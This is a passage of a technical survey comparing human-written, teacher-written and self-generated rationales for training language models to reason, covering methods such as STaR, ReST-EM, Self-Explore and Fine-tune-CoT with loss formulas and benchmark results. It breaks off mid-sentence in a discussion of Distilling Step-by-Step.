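# Human-written, teacher-written and self-generated rationales for training language models to reason

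## What a rationale is, and the three sources being compared

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can train it to work through a problem before answering by giving it worked solutions to imitate. A rationale is all the written reasoning that leads from the question to the answer in such a solution. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace when it is long and exploratory. The term predates current models. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) used "answer rationale" for a natural-language explanation, mixed with algebra, that justifies a solution, and compared it to the working that examiners require students to show.

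Rationales for training can come from people, from a stronger model (the teacher), or from the model being trained (the student). When the student generates its own, it samples solutions and the developer normally keeps only those that pass a check. Human labour and teacher output both cost money, so the question is whether they improve the student's reasoning more than training on its own solutions would.

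### One problem, three rationales

A café bakes 3 trays of 8 muffins. It sells half of them in the morning and 4 more in the afternoon. How many muffins are left?

- A person might write: 3 × 8 = 24, and 24/2 − 4 = 8.
- A teacher model might write: First find how many muffins the café bakes. There are 3 trays with 8 muffins each, so 3 × 8 = 24. In the morning the café sells half of these, 24 ÷ 2 = 12, which leaves 24 − 12 = 12. In the afternoon it sells 4 more, so 12 − 4 = 8. The café has 8 muffins left.
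- The student might write: 3 trays of 8 is 24 muffins. Half is 12. 12 + 4 = 16, so 16 muffins are left. 24 − 16 = 8. The answer is 8.

All three rationales arrive at 8. The person puts both sales into one expression and doesn't explain why it works. The teacher spells out every step. The student's version has one wrong word, which describes the 16 muffins sold as the ones left. The subtraction that follows makes sense only if those muffins were sold.

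The same contrast between terse human solutions and wordy model solutions appears in real data. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compares human solutions to 1,000 competition algebra problems with solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4. To find the distance between two points in one problem, the human solution puts the numbers directly into the distance formula, then adds a second method that uses a known right triangle. GPT-4 states the general formula, substitutes the numbers, and simplifies line by line. Across all the problems, the human solutions averaged about 162 tokens and GPT-4's about 327.

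### What training on a rationale does

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, further training that raises the probability of given target texts. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down. For a training set D of N examples it comes to:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

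Here x is the question, y is the target text (rationale plus answer), t runs over the tokens of y, and π_θ is the probability that a student with parameters θ assigns to the next token. At each position, the student receives the question and the target text so far, and the loss falls as the student assigns more probability to the actual next token. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6.

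The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. If the student's own attempt at the muffin problem goes into the training set, fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the mistaken "left" just as it would a correct "sold". Something other than the formula therefore has to ensure that the text is good.

"Distillation" can mean training a student model on text that a teacher model wrote. It can also mean training the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens, which provides more information than the written token alone but requires access to the teacher's token probabilities.

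Training a model on solution steps can work better than training it on answers alone. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of test problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) used much harder problems, on which their models scored between 3% and 7%. Training on full solutions raised accuracy by a relative 10%, but models that wrote out steps before answering did worse than models that answered at once, probably because they were too weak for their own derivations to help. Rationales can evidently be useful as training text before the model being trained can produce useful ones itself.

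### The answer filter and what it lets through

Developers normally apply an answer filter to sampled rationales, whether they come from a teacher or from the student. In the procedure Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) describe in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, developers sample several solutions to each question with a known final answer, discard those whose final answer does not match, and fine-tune on the rest. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used this filter on rationales from a large teacher in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, and warned that a matching answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. With five options, a blind guess passes one time in five. A rationale that passes with faulty reasoning, such as the muffin student's attempt, is a false positive.

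The filter also determines which problems stay in the training set. Coverage is the share of training problems for which a source supplies at least one usable rationale. Datasets in which people wrote a solution to every problem have full coverage. A model covers only the problems it can solve within the allowed number of attempts. This limit is a serious problem for self-training because, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR*, a student gets no direct training signal from a problem on which all its attempts fail.

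### Whose text the student trains on

Training on rationales from people or a teacher is off-policy, meaning that the text does not come from the current version of the student. During training, the student practises continuing only text that others wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, which it has not practised recovering from. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

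On-policy training uses text that the student has just produced. A stored batch of self-generated rationales starts out on-policy but becomes less so as training changes the student. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model instead writes new solutions throughout training and receives a reward whenever one passes an automatic check. On-policy training can also use a teacher. In on-policy distillation, as *OPRD* (2026) describes it, the student writes a response, and training then compares the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities at every point in that response.

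Off-policy text can lie nearer to the student or farther from it. Fit means how probable a rationale already is under the student before training, and the usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the fine-tuning loss per token. If the student gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; at one tenth, it is 10. Lower perplexity means that the student gave the text a higher probability. Ren and colleagues found that two students, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, both had lower perplexity on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, even when the model that wrote the solutions was not the student itself.

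### Scoring the student

The plainest score is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimate. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average this over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

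The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 samples are right, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The simpler estimate, 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Their model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

A gap that wide means that the model could solve many problems it did not solve reliably. Training may close the gap without enabling the model to solve anything it couldn't solve before, so a rise in pass@1 alone is weak evidence of new ability. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. As Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model for longer on the same solutions, its single-guess score kept rising, but its score with 100 guesses peaked early and then fell sharply because the samples had become too alike.

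Four benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this field:

- CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, has 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, written by crowd workers.
- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions in five grades of difficulty; MATH-500 is a subset of 500.
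- AIME is an American invitational contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. *TeamTR* (2026) describes the usual practice of pooling a year's two papers into 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points.

The strongest models now score close to the maximum on these tests. *MathArena* (2025) already described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME. It finds such contests still useful for evaluating smaller models and for measuring the effect of a new training method, which is how comparisons of rationale sources use them.

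### How the sources came into use

Human-written rationales came first, with a set of 100,000 algebra problems in 2017 and then MATH and GSM8K in 2021. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on its own filtered rationales, and late that year Ho and colleagues used a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters to teach students with as few as 0.3 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the usual teachers in 2023 and 2024. *TinyGSM* (2023) consists of word problems and Python solutions generated entirely by GPT-3.5, and training on it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%. Since 2025 the teachers have mostly been reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write long exploratory traces before they answer. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired a range of these teachers with a range of students and found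 no simple rule for which teacher suits which student, as teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than one with 32 billion.

### Why a raw win for one source explains little

Suppose a student trained on a teacher's rationales beats an identical student trained on rationales it generated itself. The teacher probably solved more of the training problems. Its solutions were probably longer, worded differently and more often sound, and they cost more. The result shows that the teacher's rationales were better overall, but not which of these differences mattered. Six such differences confound comparisons between the three sources.

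1. Problems covered. A stronger source gets more of the hard problems through the answer filter, so its student trains on different questions as well as different prose.

2. Rationales per problem. Human datasets usually offer one solution to each problem, while a model can write dozens. Ho and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and raised the number of rationales per problem from one to as many as 64. Their largest student went from 33% to 53% on a set of arithmetic word problems.

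3. Length. Longer rationales give the student more tokens to learn from and more intermediate steps, but the benefit is not steady. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on algebra, accuracy was 20.6% with the human solutions, 30.2% with GPT-4's ordinary ones at twice the length, and 23.9% with GPT-4's step-by-step ones at nearly three times. Teachers differ among themselves too. *Compress-Distill* (2026) sampled from two of similar accuracy and found the traces of one roughly half as long as the other's.

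4. Style. Wording, layout and the size of each step affect how easily a given student learns from a text, whatever its content. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) treats content and accessibility as distinct but interacting: a familiar phrasing can carry a wrong step, and a valid derivation can remain hard for a particular student to learn.

5. Correctness. Sources differ in how many false positives they let in, and human text is not uniformly good. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, compared two crowdsourced sets of explanations for the same 120 commonsense questions. Raters found useful background knowledge in 86% of the explanations from one set and 30% of those from the other. A result for "human rationales" may therefore be a result for one set of annotators and their instructions.

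6. Price. Equal numbers of rationales do not mean equal spending. The computation needed to generate a token grows in proportion to a model's size, so Bansal and colleagues allowed a 9-billion-parameter model three samples for every one from its 27-billion-parameter sibling. On those terms, at the smaller of two budgets, the weaker model's data had 11% higher coverage of MATH and 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem, along with a false-positive rate 7% higher. Earlier work had found self-generated data inferior to a stronger model's, but it had spent more on sampling from the stronger one.

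Developers also select on several of these criteria at once. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) lists filters for correct answers, length and suitability to the student as common in distillation, so two teachers' data may differ partly because of what the developers removed.

Controlling for one difference between the sources tends to change another. Spending the same amount on each source produces different numbers of rationales. Keeping only the problems that every source solved removes the hard ones, where a teacher may have the most to add. Length is also hard to equalize. When *Compress-Distill* had other models shorten both teachers' traces, the terser teacher's traces were still shorter.

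## The case for self-generated rationales

A developer can train a student on its own solutions using questions with known answers, without annotators or a teacher. Training on self-generated rationales clearly works better than training on answers alone. The comparison with human-written and teacher-written rationales is harder to settle, because the best-known early paper did not include it and later results depend on how capable the student was at the start and how the developer sampled from it.

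### One round of STaR

Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. The method needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and a few questions with written rationales (ten in the commonsense experiments).

1. Few-shot sampling. The developer places the handful of worked examples before each training question, and the model continues the pattern with a rationale and an answer. STaR takes one attempt per question and always picks the most probable next token, which is known as greedy decoding.
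2. Answer filter. The developer keeps the rationales whose final answer is right.
3. Rationalization. For each question that the model got wrong, the developer asks again with the right answer marked in the prompt. One such prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and has the word "CORRECT" beside "grocery cart". If the new rationale ends in the right answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed, as though the model had worked without it.
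4. Retraining. The developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything kept so far in the round. Going back to the original each time, instead of training the latest version further, limits overfitting. The fine-tuned model then writes the rationales for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Rationalization brings failed questions back into training. Its effect was clearest on a toy task, adding two numbers digit by digit with the carries written out. The pretrained model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with rationalization raised that to 32%. Without the hints, the model learned in stages, doing poorly on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% across one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales.

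The hint also lets the model reach the right answer without reasoning. In one variant, Zelikman and colleagues included some hinted examples in training, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. When asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that an airport is a place to wait for flights, but answered "train station". Some later researchers dropped rationalization because it produced too many false positives, though newer self-distillation methods use hints again in another form.

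### Why filtering approximates a policy gradient

A policy gradient is the reinforcement-learning rule for changing a model's parameters so that its expected reward goes up. Let the reward be 1 if the sampled answer ŷ matches the known answer y, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward over all training questions is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i,\hat y_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\big]$$

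where r̂ is the sampled rationale. Only the sampling probabilities depend on the parameters θ, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\hat r_i,\hat y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

The indicator is 0 when the answer is wrong, so the sample drops out of the sum, just as it would under the answer filter. A sample with a correct answer contributes the gradient of its text's log-probability, the same gradient that supervised fine-tuning follows. A small fine-tuning step on fresh, filtered samples therefore uses an estimate of the policy gradient.

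STaR departs from this by decoding greedily instead of sampling at random, which makes the estimate less noisy but limits training to one rationale per question. It also takes many gradient steps on the same batch, so most of the training is off-policy.

The derivation also explains a weakness, which is that training can in effect neglect the hard questions. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, point out that the gradient of a success probability p is p times the gradient of log p. Compared with maximizing log p, maximizing p therefore multiplies the gradient by 0.5 for a question that the student solves half the time, and by 0.01 for one that it solves 1% of the time.

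### What STaR's results compare

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA this nearly matched a GPT-3 model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. On GSM8K the relative gain was large, but the model still got nine in ten problems wrong. Rationalization made little difference there, since it let the model solve only another 0.5% of the training problems.

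Neither results table includes GPT-J trained on human rationales, although these existed for both datasets. GSM8K comes with human-written solutions, and an earlier project had crowdsourced explanations for CommonsenseQA. The tables therefore show that training on a model's own rationales works better than training on answers alone, but not how it compares with training on human rationales.

The STaR paper compares self-generated and human-written rationales in a small rater study. It used 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after STaR training. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked three explanations for ten of the questions: one from the model before STaR training, one from the model after it, and one from the crowdsourced collection of human rationales. They were 74% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the human one (p < .001) and 30% more likely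 to prefer it to the one from before training (p = .039).

Zelikman and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people, not as evidence of human-level reasoning. Their examples support this. In a later release of the human collection, one sentence about rivers flowing through valleys appears word for word more than 400 times. In the study itself, the human explanation of why "forgetting" is the opposite of "remembering" was "Health complications". The choice of questions also favoured the model, which had answered all of them correctly, and a careful human author might well have beaten it.

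Phan and colleagues compared STaR with training on human-written solutions, a comparison missing from the STaR paper's tables. They trained PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the question. On GSM8K, STaR reached 53.5%, while training on the human solutions reached 58.6%. But rejection sampling, a simpler way of using self-generated rationales, reached 77.9%. It draws four new solutions per question at each training step and trains on the correct ones.

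The gap between those two self-training scores is far larger than the gap between STaR and the human solutions. Phan and colleagues attribute STaR's problems to stale rationales. The model trains for many steps on one fixed set, nearly memorizes it, and reproduces the same text by greedy decoding in the next round. On 19 of 27 tasks in another benchmark, the loss on an entire rationale fell below 0.01, which means the model could recall it almost perfectly.

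Their own method, TRICE, keeps one correct rationale per question in memory and replaces it whenever a fresh sample succeeds. It scored 74.7% and found a valid rationale for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, while STaR found one for 80.2%. They suggest that the human solutions did worse than fresh samples because most of the tokens in a solution reflect its author's phrasing, so the fine-tuning loss puts more weight on style than on substance. These results come from one model under prompt tuning, and fine-tuning all the weights might change the margins.

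### Many solutions per problem

The simplest alternative to using a single greedy rationale is to sample many. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* and called their method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a student on GSM8K's human solutions, then sampled 100 solutions per training problem from it and discarded those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic. They kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations, added these to the human solutions, and retrained from the pretrained model.

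Meta's LLaMA-7B rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter version didn't improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The larger model got about 89 of its 100 samples right, but they contained only 2.8 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 5.3 for the smaller model. The larger model had learned the human solutions so well that it mostly repeated them. The paper's headline figure of 49.3% for LLaMA-7B comes from training on samples pooled from four models, some larger than LLaMA-7B, so it isn't a result for self-training alone.

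Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, went further and left human solutions out of the training set. Their method, ReST-EM, takes its name from expectation-maximization, a general technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution text. Let O = 1 mean that a solution y succeeds. The aim is to raise the log-probability of success, which means summing over every possible solution. That sum is intractable, so the method raises a lower bound on it instead:

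$$\log \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,p(O{=}1\mid x,y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(O{=}1\mid x,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here q is any distribution over solutions, and KL measures how far it lies from the model's own. Each round has two steps.

- The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the best q. With a reward of 0 or 1, that is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions deleted and the rest scaled up to sum to one. If the student solves a problem 20% of the time, each correct solution becomes five times as probable. In practice the developer samples and filters.
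- The maximization step holds q fixed and changes the model to make solutions drawn from q more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning on the filtered samples, again starting from the base model.

Neither step can lower the bound if it is carried out exactly. In practice, Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions for each MATH problem and 64 for each APPS programming problem, where a solution is correct if the program passes its tests. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, which partly corrects the bias towards easy problems. With 32 samples, a problem with a 90% success rate yields about 29 correct solutions and one with a 10% rate yields about three. Under the cap, the easier problem contributes about three times as many solutions as the harder one, instead of nine times as many.

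The students were models from Google's PaLM 2 family. On both MATH and APPS, fine-tuning on self-generated solutions beat fine-tuning on the human ones, with the widest margin for the largest model, PaLM 2-L. The gain on MATH was 5.94% for PaLM 2-S and 6.34% for PaLM 2-L, so the benefit didn't shrink with model size as it had for Yuan and colleagues. Repeating the loop helped on MATH, where PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS, which has less than a third as many training problems, a second round made the model worse, probably because it overfitted.

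This comparison used up to ten self-generated solutions per problem but usually only one human solution, so Singh and colleagues also ran a version with equal numbers. They took the roughly 5,000 of MATH's 7,500 training problems for which the model had at least one correct solution, and trained on either one human solution or one randomly chosen model solution per problem. Training on the model's solutions still gave better results.

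That is good evidence that a strong student can learn more per rationale from its own text than from MATH's terse human solutions. The comparison leaves out the other 2,500 problems, which have human solutions but none from the model. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so small margins deserve some caution. In a related test, accuracy dipped slightly when they increased the dataset from 2,000 questions to 4,000, which they attributed to variance between runs.

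They then trained the smaller PaLM 2-S on PaLM 2-L's solutions. Training on one of these solutions per problem worked better than training on the human solutions. With several per problem, PaLM 2-L's solutions also worked better than PaLM 2-S's own. Singh and colleagues think this is because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the training problems. The paper makes the strongest early case against human rationales, but this last result favors a teacher's rationales over self-generated ones.

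### A weak student gives a different ranking

PaLM 2-L could already solve a good part of MATH before any training. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) started with far weaker models. Given two worked examples, Llama-2-7B solved 5% of GSM8K and Llama-2-13B solved 3%. In each round, the researchers sampled 96 solutions per training problem, kept the correct ones and retrained from the base model, much as in ReST-EM.

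| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated solutions, from a two-example prompt | 31% | 40% |
| Human solutions | 41% | 48% |
| Self-generated solutions, sampled after training on human ones | 48% | 53% |

Self-training from almost nothing raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score sixfold, but still left it ten points below the score from training on human solutions. Training on the human solutions first and then on the model's own samples gave the best result. The human solutions taught the model to solve many of the problems, and its own samples then added variety that a single human solution per problem could not.

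### The student's solutions against GPT-4's and Gemini's

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared training a student model on its own solutions with training it on those of much stronger models. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, on these problems and solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned student, kept up to four correct and varied ones, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those.

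The copy trained on student-written solutions did better at every dataset size, and about as well as a model trained on twice as many problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini. Part of the advantage could have come from having four solutions per problem instead of one, so the researchers repeated the test with one solution per problem from each source. The copy trained on the student's solutions still did better by more than one percentage point. Setlur and colleagues found that the base model assigned a higher probability to the student's solutions than to the teachers', and they argue that a model memorizes less when the text is easier to fit.

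Doubling the data reduces errors only modestly. In the same experiments, the error rate fell roughly as the dataset size to the power −0.15 on GSM8K and −0.05 on MATH. At those rates, doubling the data removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

The student also relied on its teachers, GPT-4 and Gemini, which wrote the problems, supplied the answers for the filter, and provided the solutions the student was first trained on. The experiment shows that once a student has learned from a teacher, its own restatement of the material is better training text than the original, but it doesn't show how well the student would have done without a teacher.

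### Learning from wrong solutions

Every method so far, except for a refinement within TRICE, discards failed attempts. These attempts contain useful information because they usually go wrong at one particular step. For example, a student working on the muffin problem might write 3 × 8 = 24, then 24 ÷ 2 = 12, then 12 + 4 = 16, getting only the last step wrong.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*, find that step automatically. From each point in a failed solution, the student tries four times to finish the problem. The first step after which no attempt succeeds counts as the "first pit". The researchers then pair that step with a correct continuation from just before it, and train on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the loss

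$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y⁺ is the good continuation, y⁻ the bad step, x the question together with the steps before the error, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student makes the good continuation more likely relative to the bad step than the frozen copy does, and β sets how strongly the loss responds.

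Three 7-billion-parameter models scored 10 to 13 points higher on GSM8K, and 2 to 3.5 points higher on MATH, than they did after fine-tuning on the human solutions. Locating the error helped DeepSeek-Math-7B, which reached 74.8% on GSM8K when training contrasted whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, and 78.5% when it contrasted them at the first pit. Contrasting whole solutions also lowers the probability of the sound steps in a failed attempt, such as 3 × 8 = 24.

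Setlur and colleagues applied a close variant to their student and found that adding these contrasts helped about as much as using eight times as much teacher data. By the exponents above, that is roughly 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on MATH. Ordinary pairing of right and wrong solutions did not improve on the fine-tuned student. They also prove that, under an idealized choice of pairs, step-level DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, meaning how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer.

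Hwang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model would find and repair the errors better, but using GPT-4 helped very little. On a set of 5,800 problems, a Mistral-7B student that supplied its own corrections reached 68.5% on GSM8K. When GPT-4 located each error and wrote the correction, the student reached 69.1%, or about nine more correct answers out of 1,319. Corrections from DeepSeek-Math-7B, which is better at math than the student, gave only 66.8%. Hwang and colleagues think this was because its text was too unlike the student's own.

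### Problems the student never solves

All of this depends on the student sometimes being right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 7 |
| 1% | 47% | nearly 100% | 69 |
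| 0.1% | 6.2% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 9.5% | about 6,900 |

At a 1% success rate, 64 samples include at least one correct solution a little less than half the time. At 0.01%, they almost never do, and each further tenfold drop in the success rate requires ten times as many samples. The few solutions accepted on such problems are also the most likely to be false positives.

The measured coverage is consistent with this. GPT-J, with one greedy attempt per problem in each round, eventually trained on 28.7% of GSM8K, even with hints. PaLM 2-L, with 32 samples per problem, covered about two thirds of MATH.

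Training on easier problems can raise a model's success rate on harder ones, however. If the rate on a problem rises from 0.01% to 1%, the next round has a real chance of including that problem. This happened in STaR's addition task, where learning to add numbers of one length made the next length learnable. The model must be able to solve some problems at the start, and not every model can. Zelikman and colleagues report that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

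### From rounds to reinforcement learning

From 2025, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaced these rounds as the main way to train a reasoning model on its own solutions, although earlier evidence had not favored it. Havrilla and colleagues compared their sample-and-retrain loop with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the model continually on fresh samples. When both methods started from students trained on human solutions, PPO did slightly worse. The 7-billion-parameter model scored at best 46% with PPO, compared with 48% with the loop. They concluded that neither method got the students to explore much beyond solutions they could already produce, a finding relevant to whether self-training adds new ability.

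The change became visible in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning the model on rationales from any source.

The newer method follows the same policy gradient as STaR but removes its two shortcuts. The model samples solutions at random instead of greedily, and its training text stays close to on-policy. The model also learns from wrong solutions. In a common version, it writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's weight is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25. The two correct solutions then get a weight of 0.75, so training makes them more likely, and the six wrong ones get a weight of -0.25, so training makes them less likely. TRICE had used a similar subtraction in 2023 to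 make its gradient less noisy.

The coverage limit remains. If all eight solutions are wrong, the average is zero and so is every weight.

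## The case for rationales from a stronger model

A stronger model may solve a problem on its first attempt when all of the student's attempts fail, and the developer can add that solution directly to the student's training set. The case for teacher-written rationales starts from this difference and has three premises.

The first advantage of a stronger teacher is that it solves problems the student can't, so its training set covers more problems. This advantage is easy to overstate, because models tend to find the same problems hard. Ho and colleagues found that their teacher was less accurate on the questions its students got wrong than on the ones they got right.

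The second premise is that the teacher uses methods the student rarely tries. Self-training can only reinforce what the student samples, whereas fine-tuning can use any text. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that a teacher's most valuable steps, such as a non-obvious way to split up a problem, are often unfamiliar to the student. A developer who keeps only the steps with a low loss under the student would then discard the best ones. Whether a small student can learn from such steps depends partly on which teacher the developer picks.

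The third premise is that copying a solution takes less compute than finding it by trial and error. Where a student needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of one correct solution, a teacher that solves the problem half the time needs one. Even if each teacher attempt takes 100 times as much compute as a student attempt, the student needs 69 times as much compute in total. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some theoretical support, using a simplified reasoning task in which a model has to learn to backtrack efficiently. It proves that fine-tuning a base model on the traces of a model already trained by reinforcement learning gives similar efficiency to reinforcement learning, so the search has to happen only once, when the teacher is trained.

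If all three premises hold, a student trained on a teacher's rationales should reason better than the same student trained on its own rationales. But the first and third premises are much weaker for problems that the student already solves fairly often. The teacher's rationales should therefore have a large advantage when the problems are hard or the student is weak, and a small one otherwise.

### Small students of GPT-3 and PaLM

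Ho and colleagues called their 2022 method Fine-tune-CoT, where CoT stands for chain of thought. Their main teacher was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They gave it each question followed by the words "Let's think step by step", let it write up to 128 tokens, asked for a final answer, and applied the answer filter. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the result. The teacher needed no worked examples, so the same procedure served for all 12 of their tasks. With one rationale per question, the accuracies of the teacher and the largest student, in percent, included these:

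| Task | Teacher | Student, untrained but prompted to reason | Student trained on answers alone | Student trained on the teacher's rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (MultiArith) | 78.9 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 |
| Working out dates | 73.9 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 60.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 50.2 | 31.1 | 33.8 | 64.4 |
| GSM8K | 40.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 20.0 | 76.2 | 56.8 |

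A teacher seemed necessary because the untrained student did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice tasks, so most of its own rationales that passed a filter for correct answers would have passed by luck. However, Ho and colleagues did not test training on the student's own rationales. They compared training on the teacher's rationales with training on answers alone.

The gains also varied widely by task. The trained student beat its teacher at tracking objects, but it had trained on that one task and the teacher had not. The student barely improved on GSM8K, and on CommonsenseQA it did much worse when trained on rationales than when trained on answers alone. Some of the gain came from familiar phrasing, because many of these datasets reuse sentence templates. When Ho and colleagues put each template in either the training set or the test set, but not both, the student's score fell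 from 34% to 21% on the word problems and from 60% to 49% on dates.

They also examined by hand whether the answer filter was strict enough. On the date task, the filter accepted 170 of the teacher's rationales, and 47 of those contained a wrong or misleading step. The researchers trained students on three versions of this data and tested them on 111 questions (accuracy in percent):

| Training data | 1.3-billion student | 6.7-billion student |
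|---|---|---|
| All 170 rationales with right answers | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| Only the 123 with sound reasoning | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| 123 drawn at random from the 170 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

Adding 47 flawed rationales to 123 sound ones helped both students. But the hand-checked set beat a random set of the same size, in which about 34 rationales would have been flawed. The smallest student scored 17.1% on all three sets, about what guessing would give. For the largest student, the gaps were only six and five test questions, so the exact margins mean little. Still, careful checking seems to help only if the developer can replace the rationales it removes, which is easy with a teacher available.

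Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used rationales differently. Their teacher was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and their students were T5 models with between 220 million and 11 billion. They treated the answer and the rationale as two separate tasks, with a prefix on the question to indicate which one the student should produce:

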